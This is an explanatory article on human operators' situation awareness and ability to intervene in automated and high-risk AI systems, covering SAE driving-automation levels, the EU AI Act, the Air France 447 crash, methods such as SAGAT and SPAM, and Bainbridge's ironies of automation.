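# Situational awareness and controllability: human operators of high-risk AI systems

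## The operator's task in an automated system

Automated systems now fly aircraft, keep cars in their lanes, dose insulin and flag suspicious areas on medical scans. In most of these settings, a person still uses, monitors or supervises the system and is expected to step in when something goes wrong. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this person the operator. Engineers and regulators rely on the operator as a safeguard, often the last one.

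The safeguard works only if the operator has situation awareness and the system is controllable. Situation awareness means perceiving what matters, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. A system is controllable if someone can still stop it, correct it or take it over in time. Researchers have worked on these problems for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, and with the spread of AI the problems now also arise in hospitals, recruitment and road traffic.

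In human-factors research, "situational awareness" refers to the operator's awareness. AI researchers also use the phrase for a different subject, what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested or is in real use.

### From the first sign to the effect

An intervention succeeds only if the system shows its state, the operator notices, understands, decides and acts, and the system responds before harm occurs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same sequence as a control loop in which a person monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes, and must then look again because the intervention has changed the situation. The paper also lists conditions for monitoring and intervening. To monitor the system, the person must have the relevant cues available, detect them and interpret them correctly. To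 intervene, the person needs permission, skill, willingness and a correct picture of the situation, and some useful action must be feasible at that moment.

A driverless taxi that loses a sensor on a two-lane road and stops just beyond a blind bend may be working as its designers intended. ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a standard that the engineering association SAE International helped to write, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot go on, and the taxi may reach that state by stopping in its own travel path. A remote operator, who looks after several of these taxis, can order it onto the shoulder. Such jobs are recent enough that the terms "remote assistance" and "remote driving" entered the standard only with the 2021 revision, according to SAE International's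 *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021).

The times in this example are invented. A lorry will reach the bend 40 seconds after the fault, and the taxi needs 10 seconds to clear the lane. The operator's time budget for getting a command to the taxi is therefore 30 seconds from the fault. The fault message takes 3 seconds to appear on her screen, and she looks at it 12 seconds later because she is busy with another vehicle. She then needs 10 seconds to work out from the camera picture that the taxi is standing behind a bend and not in a lay-by, 5 to choose what to do and 3 to enter the command. The total is 33 seconds, so the command comes 3 seconds too late even though nobody was careless and no equipment broke.

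Links can also break outright:

- The message reports a stop but not the location, so the cue that matters never reaches the screen.
- The alert arrives among a dozen others and she misses it.
- She sees it and takes the stop for an ordinary pause in traffic.
- Her employer counts unnecessary interventions against her, so she waits.
- She has authority to advise the vehicle but not to move it.
- The vehicle receives her command and cannot carry it out, because it needs the lost sensor to drive.

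Any one of these failures leaves the taxi in the lane, even if the other five links hold. If each link holds 95% of the time and the links fail independently, the whole chain holds about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). The true figure could be higher or lower because real links are not independent. A poor camera picture hampers both noticing and understanding, and time lost early is not available later. Because all six links must hold, a test of one, such as the stop button, is weak evidence about the safeguard as a whole.

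### The operator's possible roles

How the chain tends to break depends on the operator's job. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, includes a legal survey by Anne Lauber-Rönsberg that distinguishes several kinds of human involvement. For an operator, these amount to four roles, and it helps to ask of each what happens if the operator does nothing.

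Sometimes the operator does the task and the system helps. For example, a radiologist reads a head scan while software highlights suspect regions and estimates the probability of a haemorrhage. If the radiologist does nothing, the patient gets no diagnosis, and somebody will soon notice. Doing the work also keeps the radiologist familiar with the case, although a person can come to rely on the highlighted regions and examine the rest less carefully.

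An operator may instead approve each action before it takes effect, an arrangement usually called "human in the loop". Because the system does not act without approval, a failure to respond is fairly safe unless delay itself causes harm, and the operator does not have to rush to stop a process already under way. The weakness is that operators may approve actions without properly reviewing them. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, which can encourage this.

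With a "human on the loop", the default is reversed and the system carries on unless the operator stops it, so any error the operator misses goes through. The operator mostly watches a process that usually goes well, and people are poor at sustaining attention over long passive stretches. Most people seem to mean this arrangement when they speak of human supervision, and it relies the most on the operator noticing errors.

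Finally, an operator may act only on request, either when the machine reaches a situation it cannot handle or when a person contests a decision. The operator then has no duty to monitor the system and relies on the machine or the person to notice a problem. No request will come from a system that doesn't detect its own failure, or from an applicant who never learns that software rejected her.

One person can hold several of these roles. A radiologist who overrides a wrong output may also report a pattern of such errors to the software's maintainers, who can retrain it. Reporting and retraining take days or weeks and use aggregate data, so they prevent future harm but come too late for the current case.

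The roles also differ in how much they demand of the operator. Gaube and colleagues name three aims for oversight, each harder than the one before: taking over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, catching its wrong outputs, and relying on it selectively enough that person and machine together do better than either alone. Much of the evidence on taking over comes from research on cars.

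### Driving levels 2, 3 and 4

Car researchers classify driving automation by the SAE levels, which run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation under all conditions). The important changes for the operator happen between Levels 2 and 4.

| Level | Who drives while the feature is on | Who watches the road | Who deals with a failure or a system limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, with continuous help in steering and in speed | The driver | The driver, at once |
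| 3 | The system | The system | The person in the driver's seat, after a request |
| 4 | The system, within set conditions | The system | The system, which can bring the car to a safe stop |

*Levels of Automation*, a leaflet from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes the human's task more bluntly. It summarises Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor". At Level 3, the system drives and the human must be available to take over on request. At Level 4, the system drives and the human is a passenger.

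A driver using a Level 2 feature is an operator on the loop with a demanding task. The ISO taxonomy does not count a brief lapse in the feature as a system failure if it results from known design limits. A car that briefly fails to detect a faded lane marking may therefore be performing to specification, and the driver has to catch the lapse, possibly without warning.

At Level 3, the standard calls the person a fallback-ready user, who may stop watching the road but must respond to a request to intervene. In one of its examples, a traffic-jam feature reaches a crash scene it cannot get past and issues a request, and the person takes over and steers around the wreck. After such a request, the system can keep driving for "at least several seconds". The standard sets no upper limit, and experiments are needed to determine whether several seconds are enough for someone who has been reading.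 If the person does not respond, the vehicle may stop in its lane as a last resort. Some Level 3 takeovers begin without a request. In another of the standard's examples, a tyre bursts, and the person is expected to feel through the seat that something is wrong and resume driving.

At Level 4, nobody in the car has to be ready to take over. The system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, and its designers may prevent passengers from taking over because a hurried takeover could raise the risk of a crash. People still have a role, though some of them work from a control room.

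A level applies to the feature in use, not to the car, so one car can pass through several levels on a single trip, and the driver's duties change each time. A level also describes the role that the design assigns to a person, whatever that person is doing. In the standard's example, a driver who stops monitoring the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it". That is a sensible rule for sorting features, but it means that a level is not evidence that anybody is watching the road.

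### "High-risk" and "safety-critical"

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sets requirements, including human oversight, for "high-risk AI systems". *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a summary of draft European Commission guidance by the consultancy Management Solutions, explains the two ways a system can qualify. Either the system is linked to a product, or to a product's safety component, that EU product-safety law already covers, or its use appears in the list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act. That list includes certain biometric systems and software that screens job applicants.

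The product route depends on the term "safety component", which the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of July 2026, redefined. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only convenience, service efficiency or performance optimisation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For the product route to apply, the regulated product containing the AI must also need a safety assessment by an outside body. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section B of its Annex I. In civil aviation, for example, the Commission has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules under aviation law. The duties are not yet in force. The European Parliament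 gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded as safety components.

"Safety-critical" is a much older term, which engineers commonly use for a system whose failure could kill or injure people or cause serious damage, whether or not it contains AI. Some systems are both safety-critical and high-risk, such as an AI component that controls a medical device. A railway signalling system built from relays is safety-critical, but the AI Act does not cover it. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the Act even though it will not injure anybody.

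The difference matters for the operator because the Act covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety. A safety-critical system typically does harm by failing, and the failure leaves some trace that an operator could in principle notice. Recruitment software can do harm while working exactly as designed, by scoring one group of applicants lower than another. Each score may look reasonable on its own because the pattern shows only across many decisions, so a person who approves candidates one at a time may see no sign of it, even with ample time and authority.

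### Knowing enough, and being able to act

Any arrangement that relies on an operator can be assessed by asking whether the operator knows enough, when it matters, to see that action is necessary and which action to take, and whether the operator can still change the outcome. Sterz and others, as reported by Langer and colleagues, set similar conditions: an overseer needs adequate access to the relevant facts and sufficient power over the system and its effects. They add that the person must have intentions that fit the role. An operator who sees the problem and can stop it, but prefers not to hold up production, would fail only this last condition.

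Situational awareness and controllability need separate assessments because strength in one does not make up for weakness in the other. A better display does not help an operator whose commands arrive too late. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" where an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. A well-built stop function is just as useless to an operator who has lost track of the process, and this problem is probably harder to spot because an inspector who tests the function will find that it works.

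In practice, the time an operator spends working out what is happening also reduces the time left to act, but an operator who acts before understanding the situation can make matters worse. If the taxi had still been moving when its fault appeared, a remote operator who pressed "stop" at once, without looking at the map, could have stopped it behind the bend herself.

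## What situation awareness is and how it is measured

The remote operator who stops a taxi behind a blind bend may have read the fault message correctly but not understand what a stationary car means in that spot. Most human-factors researchers describe this difference between seeing something and grasping its meaning with the vocabulary that the American engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s and 1990s.

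### Endsley's three levels

The idea of situation awareness comes from aviation. An early definition from 1982, quoted in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance* (Durso, Hackworth and colleagues, 1999), covers only air combat. It describes a pilot's ability to envision the current and future positions of friendly and enemy aircraft and surface threats. Endsley widened this to any environment that changes while a person works in it. Her definition, which *A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction* (2022) takes from her 1995 paper, has three parts: perceiving what is present in a given place and period, understanding what it means, and predicting what state it will soon be in.

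Researchers divide situation awareness into three levels because each part draws on the one below. At Level 1, the operator perceives elements of the situation, as when a pilot notes the aircraft's speed, height and engine state, and the wind. At Level 2, the operator combines such elements and judges what they mean for the task, as when a power plant operator recognises from several readings together that the plant has drifted from its normal pattern. At Level 3, the operator uses that understanding to look ahead, as when a driver foresees a collision in time to avoid it.

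Goals, attention and mental models affect all three levels. The operator's goals determine which elements matter, so wind is important to a pilot on approach but not to a radiologist. Attention is limited, so an operator who is looking elsewhere can fail to perceive a cue on the screen (Level 1). Operators use a mental model, an internal picture of how something works, to interpret readings and predict what will happen next. Someone with a wrong mental model can perceive every element correctly and still misunderstand the situation. An unexpected cue can in turn make the operator drop one goal and adopt another.

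Endsley uses "situation awareness" to mean only a state of knowledge. She calls the process of reaching that state "situation assessment" and excludes decisions and performance from the definition. Even skilled decision-makers will probably decide badly if they misunderstand the situation, while people who understand it perfectly may still choose the wrong action because of poor training, or choose the right action but be unable to carry it out. This separation is relevant to the criticism, discussed later, that using situation awareness to explain errors is circular.

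An experiment on chess players suggests that comprehension and projection are different abilities. Durso and colleagues asked players questions about a game in progress. Questions about the current position separated novices from better players, but only questions about the future of the game separated intermediate players from masters.

### What the crew of Air France 447 perceived and understood

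On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation authority, the BEA, described the sequence of events in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The captain left the cockpit at about 2:02 UTC, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. At 2:10:05 the speed indications became wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes, the external tubes used to measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a backup mode called alternate law, in which the computers no longer protect the aircraft against a stall.

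In a stall, the wing meets the air at such a steep angle that it no longer produces enough lift. The pilot recovers by lowering the nose. On Flight 447, the co-pilots lost control of the flight path, and the aircraft had already stalled when the captain returned a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the speed indications failed.

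At Level 1, the crew had lost one important cue because the measured speeds disagreed, although BEA describes this inconsistency as temporary. They still had other cues, as a stall warning sounded and the aircraft shook strongly, according to *disaster air france 447* (2014), a blog's copy of a news report on the investigation. According to the magazine Aviation Safety, however, the warning does not sound when the airspeed is below 60 knots, and the speed was that low for much of the final descent. A pilot could easily take the silence to mean that the stall was over. Lowering the nose, which was the correct response, would have raised the speed and might have set the warning off again.

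The main failure was at Level 2. The crew did not connect the loss of speed indications with the procedure for that fault, recognise that the aircraft was approaching a stall, or diagnose the stall once it began. DW's *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012) reports that the chief investigator, Alain Bouillard, said the co-pilots never understood that the aircraft was stalling. Without that understanding, they had no basis for a correct projection and never took the actions that could have saved the aircraft.

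Their training helps to explain why they did not diagnose the problem from the cues. Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012) notes that the co-pilots had no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude and that the disconnection startled them. So they were interpreting a rare situation with a mental model that practice had never corrected. BEA also found that the wider profession knew that ice crystals could block the probes but misunderstood the phenomenon.

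BEA does not sort its findings by Endsley's levels, and some don't fit them neatly. The co-pilot who was not flying was late to notice that the flight path had changed, which looks like a Level 1 failure. But the flying pilot's inappropriate control inputs, which destabilised the aircraft early on, are actions, and poor awareness alone may not explain them. Sorting the findings is still useful because the remedies differ. Better probes address the missing cue and a different warning logic addresses the misleading one, but neither would teach a pilot what a high-altitude stall feels like.

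### Knowing what the automation and the team are doing

The pilots of Flight 447 also had to keep track of the aircraft's automation. They needed to know that the autopilot was off and that the change of control law had removed the stall protection. Several of BEA's recommendations concern this kind of information, according to Aviation Safety. One is about showing pilots when the flight director, which displays steering guidance on the instruments, switches off and on again.

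Car drivers have a similar problem. In *Framework for Testing Human Factors and Type Approval*, Westerhuis, Stuiver and colleagues (2021) say that a driver must know the situation on the road, what the automation is doing, and what the driver's own role is now and will soon be. A driver who has seen every car nearby may not have noticed that the steering assistance has stopped. In a 2015 study that Westerhuis and colleagues cite, drivers who were steering themselves preferred information about the driving task, while drivers using automation mostly wanted to know the automation's status.

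Westerhuis and colleagues use "situation awareness" only for awareness of the road and discuss the automation under mental models. Endsley's definition is broad enough to cover both, since the automation is another element whose state changes and whose next action the operator has to anticipate. An operator who is wrong about which mode the automation is in has mode confusion, which is one way automation reduces awareness.

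When several people are involved, researchers also have to ask who needs to know what. One approach is to study shared awareness, which is how far team members have the same understanding of the things they all need to understand. Two pilots should agree about the aircraft's height, for example, but a pilot does not need to know everything the cabin crew know.

*A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction* summarises the theory of distributed situation awareness that Neville Stanton and colleagues proposed in 2006. In this theory, awareness belongs to the whole system of people and machines, and both kinds of "agent" hold some of it. Agents see the same scene differently because their experience, training and goals differ, so their awareness need not overlap as long as it is compatible. They pass information to each other through speech, sounds, signs, displays and habits, and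 the system's performance may collapse without these exchanges. One agent can also make up for another's loss of awareness.

The theory draws on Edwin Hutchins's work on cockpits, which includes the example of an aircraft landing. The aircraft's systems use quantities such as its weight to calculate fine adjustments to the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces on the wing. The pilot moves the flap lever without knowing those calculations and can still fly perfectly well, as long as the right information reaches the right agent in time.

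That seems a fair description of a cockpit on an ordinary day, but it is less helpful for judging the operator as a safeguard, because an operator can't act on information that only the computer has. On Flight 447, the aircraft's systems detected the stall well enough to sound a warning, and three qualified pilots were in the cockpit for nearly three minutes before the impact, but none of them identified the stall for the others. Researchers can describe this as a breakdown in the exchanges between agents, but they still have to find out what each pilot knew.

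### How researchers measure awareness

According to Mantua's *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), engineers who run operational tests of new systems often have to show that the system maintains or improves its users' situation awareness, but they have no single standard method for measuring it and sometimes choose a poor one. For *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), Moens, Lydon and Cucurachi examined 14 systematic reviews covering more than 477 studies and counted 38 tools. They sort these into self-ratings, ratings by observers, probing techniques that question the operator, and physiological measures.

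The best-known probing technique is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. A test usually runs as follows:

1. The researchers work out what an operator has to know to do the task, and write questions at each of the three levels.
2. The operator works in a simulator. At a moment that the operator cannot predict, the researchers freeze the simulation and blank the displays.
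3. The operator answers a set of questions from memory.
4. The researchers compare the answers with the true state of the simulation at the freeze and mark each one right or wrong.
5. The simulation resumes. After several freezes, the researchers calculate the percentage of correct answers, preferably for each level separately.

SAGAT's main strength is that the score depends neither on the operator's opinion of herself nor on whether anything went wrong. But the method is largely limited to simulators, because nobody can freeze a real aircraft or a busy hospital ward. It also tests memory, and an operator may not need to remember something that is always on the screen. Durso and colleagues note from earlier research that air traffic controllers are sometimes surprisingly bad at recalling information they normally have in view.

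Durso's group therefore developed the Situation Present Assessment Method, or SPAM, in which operators keep working and all displays stay visible. In their 1999 study, a telephone rang at the controller's desk, the controller picked up when ready, and an experimenter read out a question with two possible answers. A timer then ran until the controller replied. Most replies are correct because the answer is usually on the screen, so the researchers use the response time as the score. A controller who knows the answer, or knows exactly where to find it, replies quickly. The time taken to pick up the telephone is separate from this score and can indicate how busy the controller is.

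SPAM suits work in which situation awareness depends largely on knowing where to find information. Its weakness is that the questions direct the operator's attention. If an experimenter asks whether two particular aircraft will come into conflict, the controller will look at that pair and may discover a problem she had missed.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which Taylor published in 1990, is much simpler. Operators rate how much attention the situation demanded, how much they had available and how well they understood the situation. Researchers commonly combine the ratings as understanding − (demand − supply). The method is cheap and works outside a simulator, but operators cannot report what they don't know they have missed. An air traffic controller who has overlooked an aircraft may sincerely give her understanding the highest rating.

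Eye tracking requires no questions or ratings, and researchers can use it continuously and in a real vehicle. A camera follows the operator's eyes, and software matches the direction of gaze to regions of the display or the road. Researchers can then calculate how often and for how long the operator looked at each region, and how quickly the operator first looked at a warning after it appeared. Westerhuis and colleagues mention eye tracking as a way to measure how long a signal draws a driver's eyes off the road.

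A gaze record is evidence about Level 1 but says very little about the higher levels. An operator who never looked at a gauge probably did not read it, but one who did look may have read it, misread it or been thinking about something else. A long look can mean careful checking or confusion. Researchers therefore have to compare physiological signals with direct measures. Zhang, Yang and colleagues reviewed studies that allow such comparisons in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined brain signals for the same purpose in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*. They recorded electrical brain activity (EEG) from 29 people and used near-infrared light to track blood oxygen in the brains of 24. Eighteen people had both measurements.

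### A SAGAT score, worked through

This example uses invented numbers. A remote operator looks after six driverless taxis in a simulator. The researchers freeze the simulation four times and ask ten questions each time: four on perception, three on comprehension and three on projection. Every question has four possible answers, so an operator who guessed would get about 25% right.

To test perception, researchers might ask which taxis are stationary. To test comprehension, they ask which stationary taxi is obstructing traffic, and to test projection, which taxi will need help within the next minute. The table also includes a second operator for comparison.

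| Level | Questions | Operator A, correct | Operator B, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 16 | 15 (94%) | 10 (63%) |
| Comprehension | 12 | 5 (42%) | 7 (58%) |
| Projection | 12 | 4 (33%) | 7 (58%) |
| All | 40 | 24 (60%) | 24 (60%) |

Both operators score 60% overall, so a report that gave only the total would not show how different their problems are. Operator A sees nearly everything but often cannot tell what it means, so larger symbols or louder alerts would help her little. She may need training, or a display that shows the taxi's position and the road layout together. Operator B misses more than a third of the basic facts but makes fairly good use of the rest.

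The level scores from a single person are also very uncertain. If someone gets five of the twelve comprehension questions right, and the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for their true success rate is about 15% to 72%. Someone who guessed every time would get five or more right in about 16% of such tests. A tester evaluating the display rather than one operator would combine results from many people.

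The scores also depend on which questions the researchers choose. If they leave out something an operator needs to know for the job, the operator can be unaware of it and still score 100%.

### One task, several measures

Durso and colleagues compared the methods at a US Federal Aviation Administration training centre. Twelve experienced instructors controlled simulated traffic in five half-hour scenarios. The researchers used SAGAT, SPAM and SART in three of these. In the other two they planted errors, such as a pilot reading back an instruction wrongly, and recorded whether and how fast the controller caught each one. To measure performance, an expert observer noted unsatisfactory behaviour and, at the end, counted the control actions still needed to get every aircraft through the sector, with fewer remaining actions meaning more efficient work.

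The controllers took almost 10 seconds to answer the telephone in the SPAM scenario and then about 4 seconds to answer the question. They caught only about half of the planted errors. Their SART ratings of understanding and situation awareness were strongly correlated (0.88), so asking about the two separately added little.

Controllers who correctly answered more SAGAT questions about the future left fewer actions undone, but those who correctly answered more questions about the present left more. The four who did well only on questions about the present left an average of 24 actions undone, compared with 8 for the two who did well only on questions about the future. Controllers who rated their own understanding higher on SART also left more actions undone. Durso and colleagues suggest that attending closely to the present may reduce a controller's capacity to plan ahead.

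Together with a rating of effort, the SAGAT answers accounted for 74% of the variation in the remaining actions, while SPAM response times accounted for about 13%. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the methods because the study had twelve participants, the statistical procedure included predictors on weak evidence, and the comparison of 24 with 8 is based on six people. The two performance measures also hardly agreed with each other, with a correlation of 0.14 in one scenario and −0.47 in another. Even so, the study gives a practical reason to report results for questions about the present and the future separately, since adding them together could cancel out the effect a tester is looking for.

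### How well awareness scores predict performance

Researchers summarise the link between awareness and performance with a correlation, r, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they rise together perfectly. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, Endsley (2021) compared SAGAT with SPAM on this link, on their sensitivity (for instance, whether scores change with training or experience) and on whether taking the measurement disturbs the work. She listed 46 papers on the link with performance. Her average correlation was 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, which would make both fairly strong predictors, with little difference in strength.

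Her averages, however, left out most of the weak results. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) showed that she had averaged only correlations that were positive and statistically significant, or nearly so. She reasoned, correctly, that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. For example, a controller's knowledge of the wind should not predict how politely he speaks to pilots. But she judged relevance by the results, and a reviewer needs to judge it before seeing them.

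The median study had 24 participants. At that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to pass even Endsley's looser threshold, so the average of the correlations that pass will be higher than 0.27 whatever the true correlation is. Endsley also scored each paper for predictiveness and gave the full score to any paper with at least one significant result. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of this size has a 41% chance of a significant result from a single test. A typical paper reported three correlations, which raises the chance of at least one significant result to 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79%.

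Bakdash and colleagues then reanalysed 38 of the papers using all 241 correlations those papers reported in detail, including 124 that Endsley's filter had excluded. The average fell from 0.46 to 0.29, and 92% of the individual correlations were below her average. The SPAM figure changed less than the SAGAT figure, so SAGAT's apparent small advantage as a predictor is uncertain. Even 0.29 may be too high, since 14 papers mentioned another 139 results without giving the numbers, mostly because the results were not significant.

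That critique covered only papers from Endsley's list. Bakdash (2021) and five co-authors followed it with their own systematic review of 678 correlations from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The average correlation between awareness and performance was 0.26. Individual correlations could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings people with better awareness scores may perform no better or even slightly worse. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis in *Ergonomics* of 265 effect sizes from 87 studies, also found a moderate positive link with performance.

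A correlation of 0.26 means that awareness scores account for about 7% of the variation in performance (0.26²). If both follow a normal distribution, about 58% of operators with above-average awareness would also perform above average, compared with 50% if there were no link. With Endsley's figure of 0.46, the share would be about 65%.

The correlation between awareness and performance may look weak partly because of the measuring instruments. Unreliable scores lower the observed correlation, which is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If awareness and performance scores both had a reliability of 0.5 (an invented figure), a true correlation of 0.52 would show up as 0.26. Short tests with a dozen questions could well be that unreliable. But researchers can rely on this explanation only if they measure the reliability, and Moens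 and colleagues found limited evidence on the quality of most tools. They recommend SAGAT as the current best practice because its validity has the most support, though they acknowledge that it is awkward to use.

Because the average correlation is low, a designer cannot reliably treat a gain in awareness as a stand-in for a gain in performance. Awareness may still matter in an emergency. Most experiments measure performance over a whole task, much of which people can do well through habit and skill. The pilots of Flight 447 needed to understand one particular thing, and competence at routine flying could not replace that understanding. A correlation across many tasks and questions is weak evidence for or against the importance of awareness in such a case.

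### Does "loss of situation awareness" explain an accident?

Investigators and researchers often name poor awareness as the cause of an accident. *Situation Awareness and Team Performance* cites a review of more than 200 aviation mishaps in which Hartel, Smith and Prince found a lack of situation awareness to be the leading causal factor. John Flach warned in 1995 that such explanations can be circular: the pilot made the error because he had lost situation awareness, and we know he had lost it because he made the error. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a related objection in 2004, arguing that such terms relabel the error while seeming to explain it, and that nobody could ever prove the label wrong.

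The objection is sound when the error is the only evidence that awareness was lost. Saying that the crew of Flight 447 lost situation awareness adds nothing to the fact that they held a stalled aircraft in the stall, and it gives an airline nothing to change. BEA's findings are more useful because they are specific. BEA found that the crew did not connect the failed speed indications with the right procedure. Investigators can compare that claim with the cockpit voice recording, and trainers can put other crews in the same position in a simulator. Even so, the investigators had to infer what the pilots understood from what they said and did, and the final report, as quoted by Occupational Health & Safety, uses the wording "likely never understood".

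Endsley's reply relies on her model's distinction between what a person knows and how well they perform. Someone can have good awareness and still perform badly, or have poor awareness without anything going wrong. Poor awareness also has causes, such as workload, a confusing display or automation that leaves the operator out of the loop, so an investigator who finds it should look for the cause.

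Distinguishing awareness from outcomes is meaningful only if awareness can be measured independently, which SAGAT and SPAM allow. Researchers question the operator before the outcome and score the answers against the state of the simulation, so the operator's errors in the task do not affect the score. In the invented example, Operator A may finish the session without an incident, and the test would still show that she often did not know which taxi was blocking the road. The controllers in Durso's study who answered well about the present but left the most work undone are a real example of the opposite combination.

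Some measures of situation awareness are not independent of performance. When researchers plant errors and count how many the operator catches, the awareness score is itself a measure of performance, so using it to explain performance is circular. Bakdash and colleagues point out that some studies do define awareness as task performance. Selecting only significant correlations is circular in a different way, because it guarantees that awareness will appear to predict performance.

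The modest correlation also shows that direct measures of awareness are not circular. If awareness scores were only performance under another name, the correlation would be close to 1 rather than 0.26. But the weak link also makes it harder to blame an accident on lost awareness, because poor awareness often does no visible harm and good awareness often does not prevent an error. An investigator who has independent evidence that an operator misunderstood the situation still has to show that a correct understanding would have led to a different action, and that there was time for that action to work.

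## How automation reduces the operator's awareness

An operator who misunderstands an emergency has often had little to do in the hours before it. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of why this matters. It is about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. A designer who thinks people are unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that this job is "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone already running the process.

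Researchers call an operator "out of the loop" when they no longer follow the process closely enough to step in well. Some causes reduce awareness and others reduce skill. An operator can lose awareness within one shift and rebuild it by studying the displays for a while, but can regain lost skill only through practice.

### Rare failures and spare attention

Drawing on vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge concluded that even highly motivated people cannot watch a source of information for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Better automation makes the task harder because it leaves less to see. If a system fails once in 10,000 hours (an invented figure), an operator who works 1,600 hours a year will see a failure about once every six years, and she will learn from all her other shifts that watching was unnecessary.

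As automation becomes more reliable, operators pay less attention to it and become less able to step in. Endsley calls this the "automation conundrum", and *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in its review of the literature on oversight.

Alarms help, but somebody still has to notice when an alarm has stopped working. Some plants make operators keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. For example, if a tank starts to leak, a controller that keeps the level constant will let in more liquid. The level looks normal until the inlet valve is fully open, so the operator has to take over late, when the problem is at its worst.

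Automation also frees attention for other tasks, which is often why an organisation buys it. The remote operator in the earlier example was busy with a second taxi because her employer had given her several to look after. Researchers call it "complacency" when an operator monitors a system too little because it has worked well so far. The word sounds like criticism, and justifying it requires a standard for how often a sensible operator would have checked the system, given how quickly the process can go wrong and what else she had to do. Without that standard, calling an operator complacent may only mean that she was looking elsewhere when the failure occurred.

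Automation doesn't always free the operator's attention. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer help, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

### Watching instead of doing

Before plants were automated, operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. According to Bainbridge, they were building up predictions and half-made decisions to use later. An operator who is controlling the process updates these continually, but one who takes over suddenly has to act on minimal information at first, and needs time to check and think before drawing on a wider understanding.

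Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this idea in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, helped people make decisions. They compared five arrangements. In the first, people decided without help. In the second, the system made recommendations. In the third, it acted once the person agreed, and in the fourth, it acted unless the person objected. In the fifth, it did everything. The expert system then failed, and people had to carry on alone.

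People working manually gave the highest percentage of correct responses and people under full automation the lowest, according to a summary by MITRE, a US research organisation. People with lower awareness also took longer to decide after the failure. People under full automation had perceived the basic facts about as well as the others but had a poorer grasp of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris therefore attributed the lower awareness more to passive processing than to a failure to look. Like Operator A in the earlier SAGAT example, these people would gain little from a larger display.

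The part of the work the person keeps also seems to matter. In a follow-up by Endsley and David Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people worked on a task that kept changing. They recovered less well from automation failures when the automation had been carrying out the actions for them.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports similar evidence from a flight experiment. Pilots tracked and monitored by hand while a computer helped with targeting. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot released the weapon. Under full automation, the computer also released the weapon. Pilots responded more slowly on the monitoring task under full automation, even though they had less to do. Having one meaningful action left to perform may have kept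 pilots under partial automation engaged with their other tasks, although the experiment did not measure engagement directly.

### Accepting instead of checking

Much of today's AI produces a judgement for a person to accept or reject, such as a diagnosis or a ranking of job applicants. The typical failure here is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without sufficiently checking it against other information. It leads to errors of omission, when the operator misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, when the operator follows wrong advice.

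Bainbridge anticipated a problem that even a diligent operator would face. An organisation often installs a computer because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can. The operator then cannot check in real time whether the computer has followed its rules correctly, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the organisation installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is odd to rely on that judgement to check the computer's answer.

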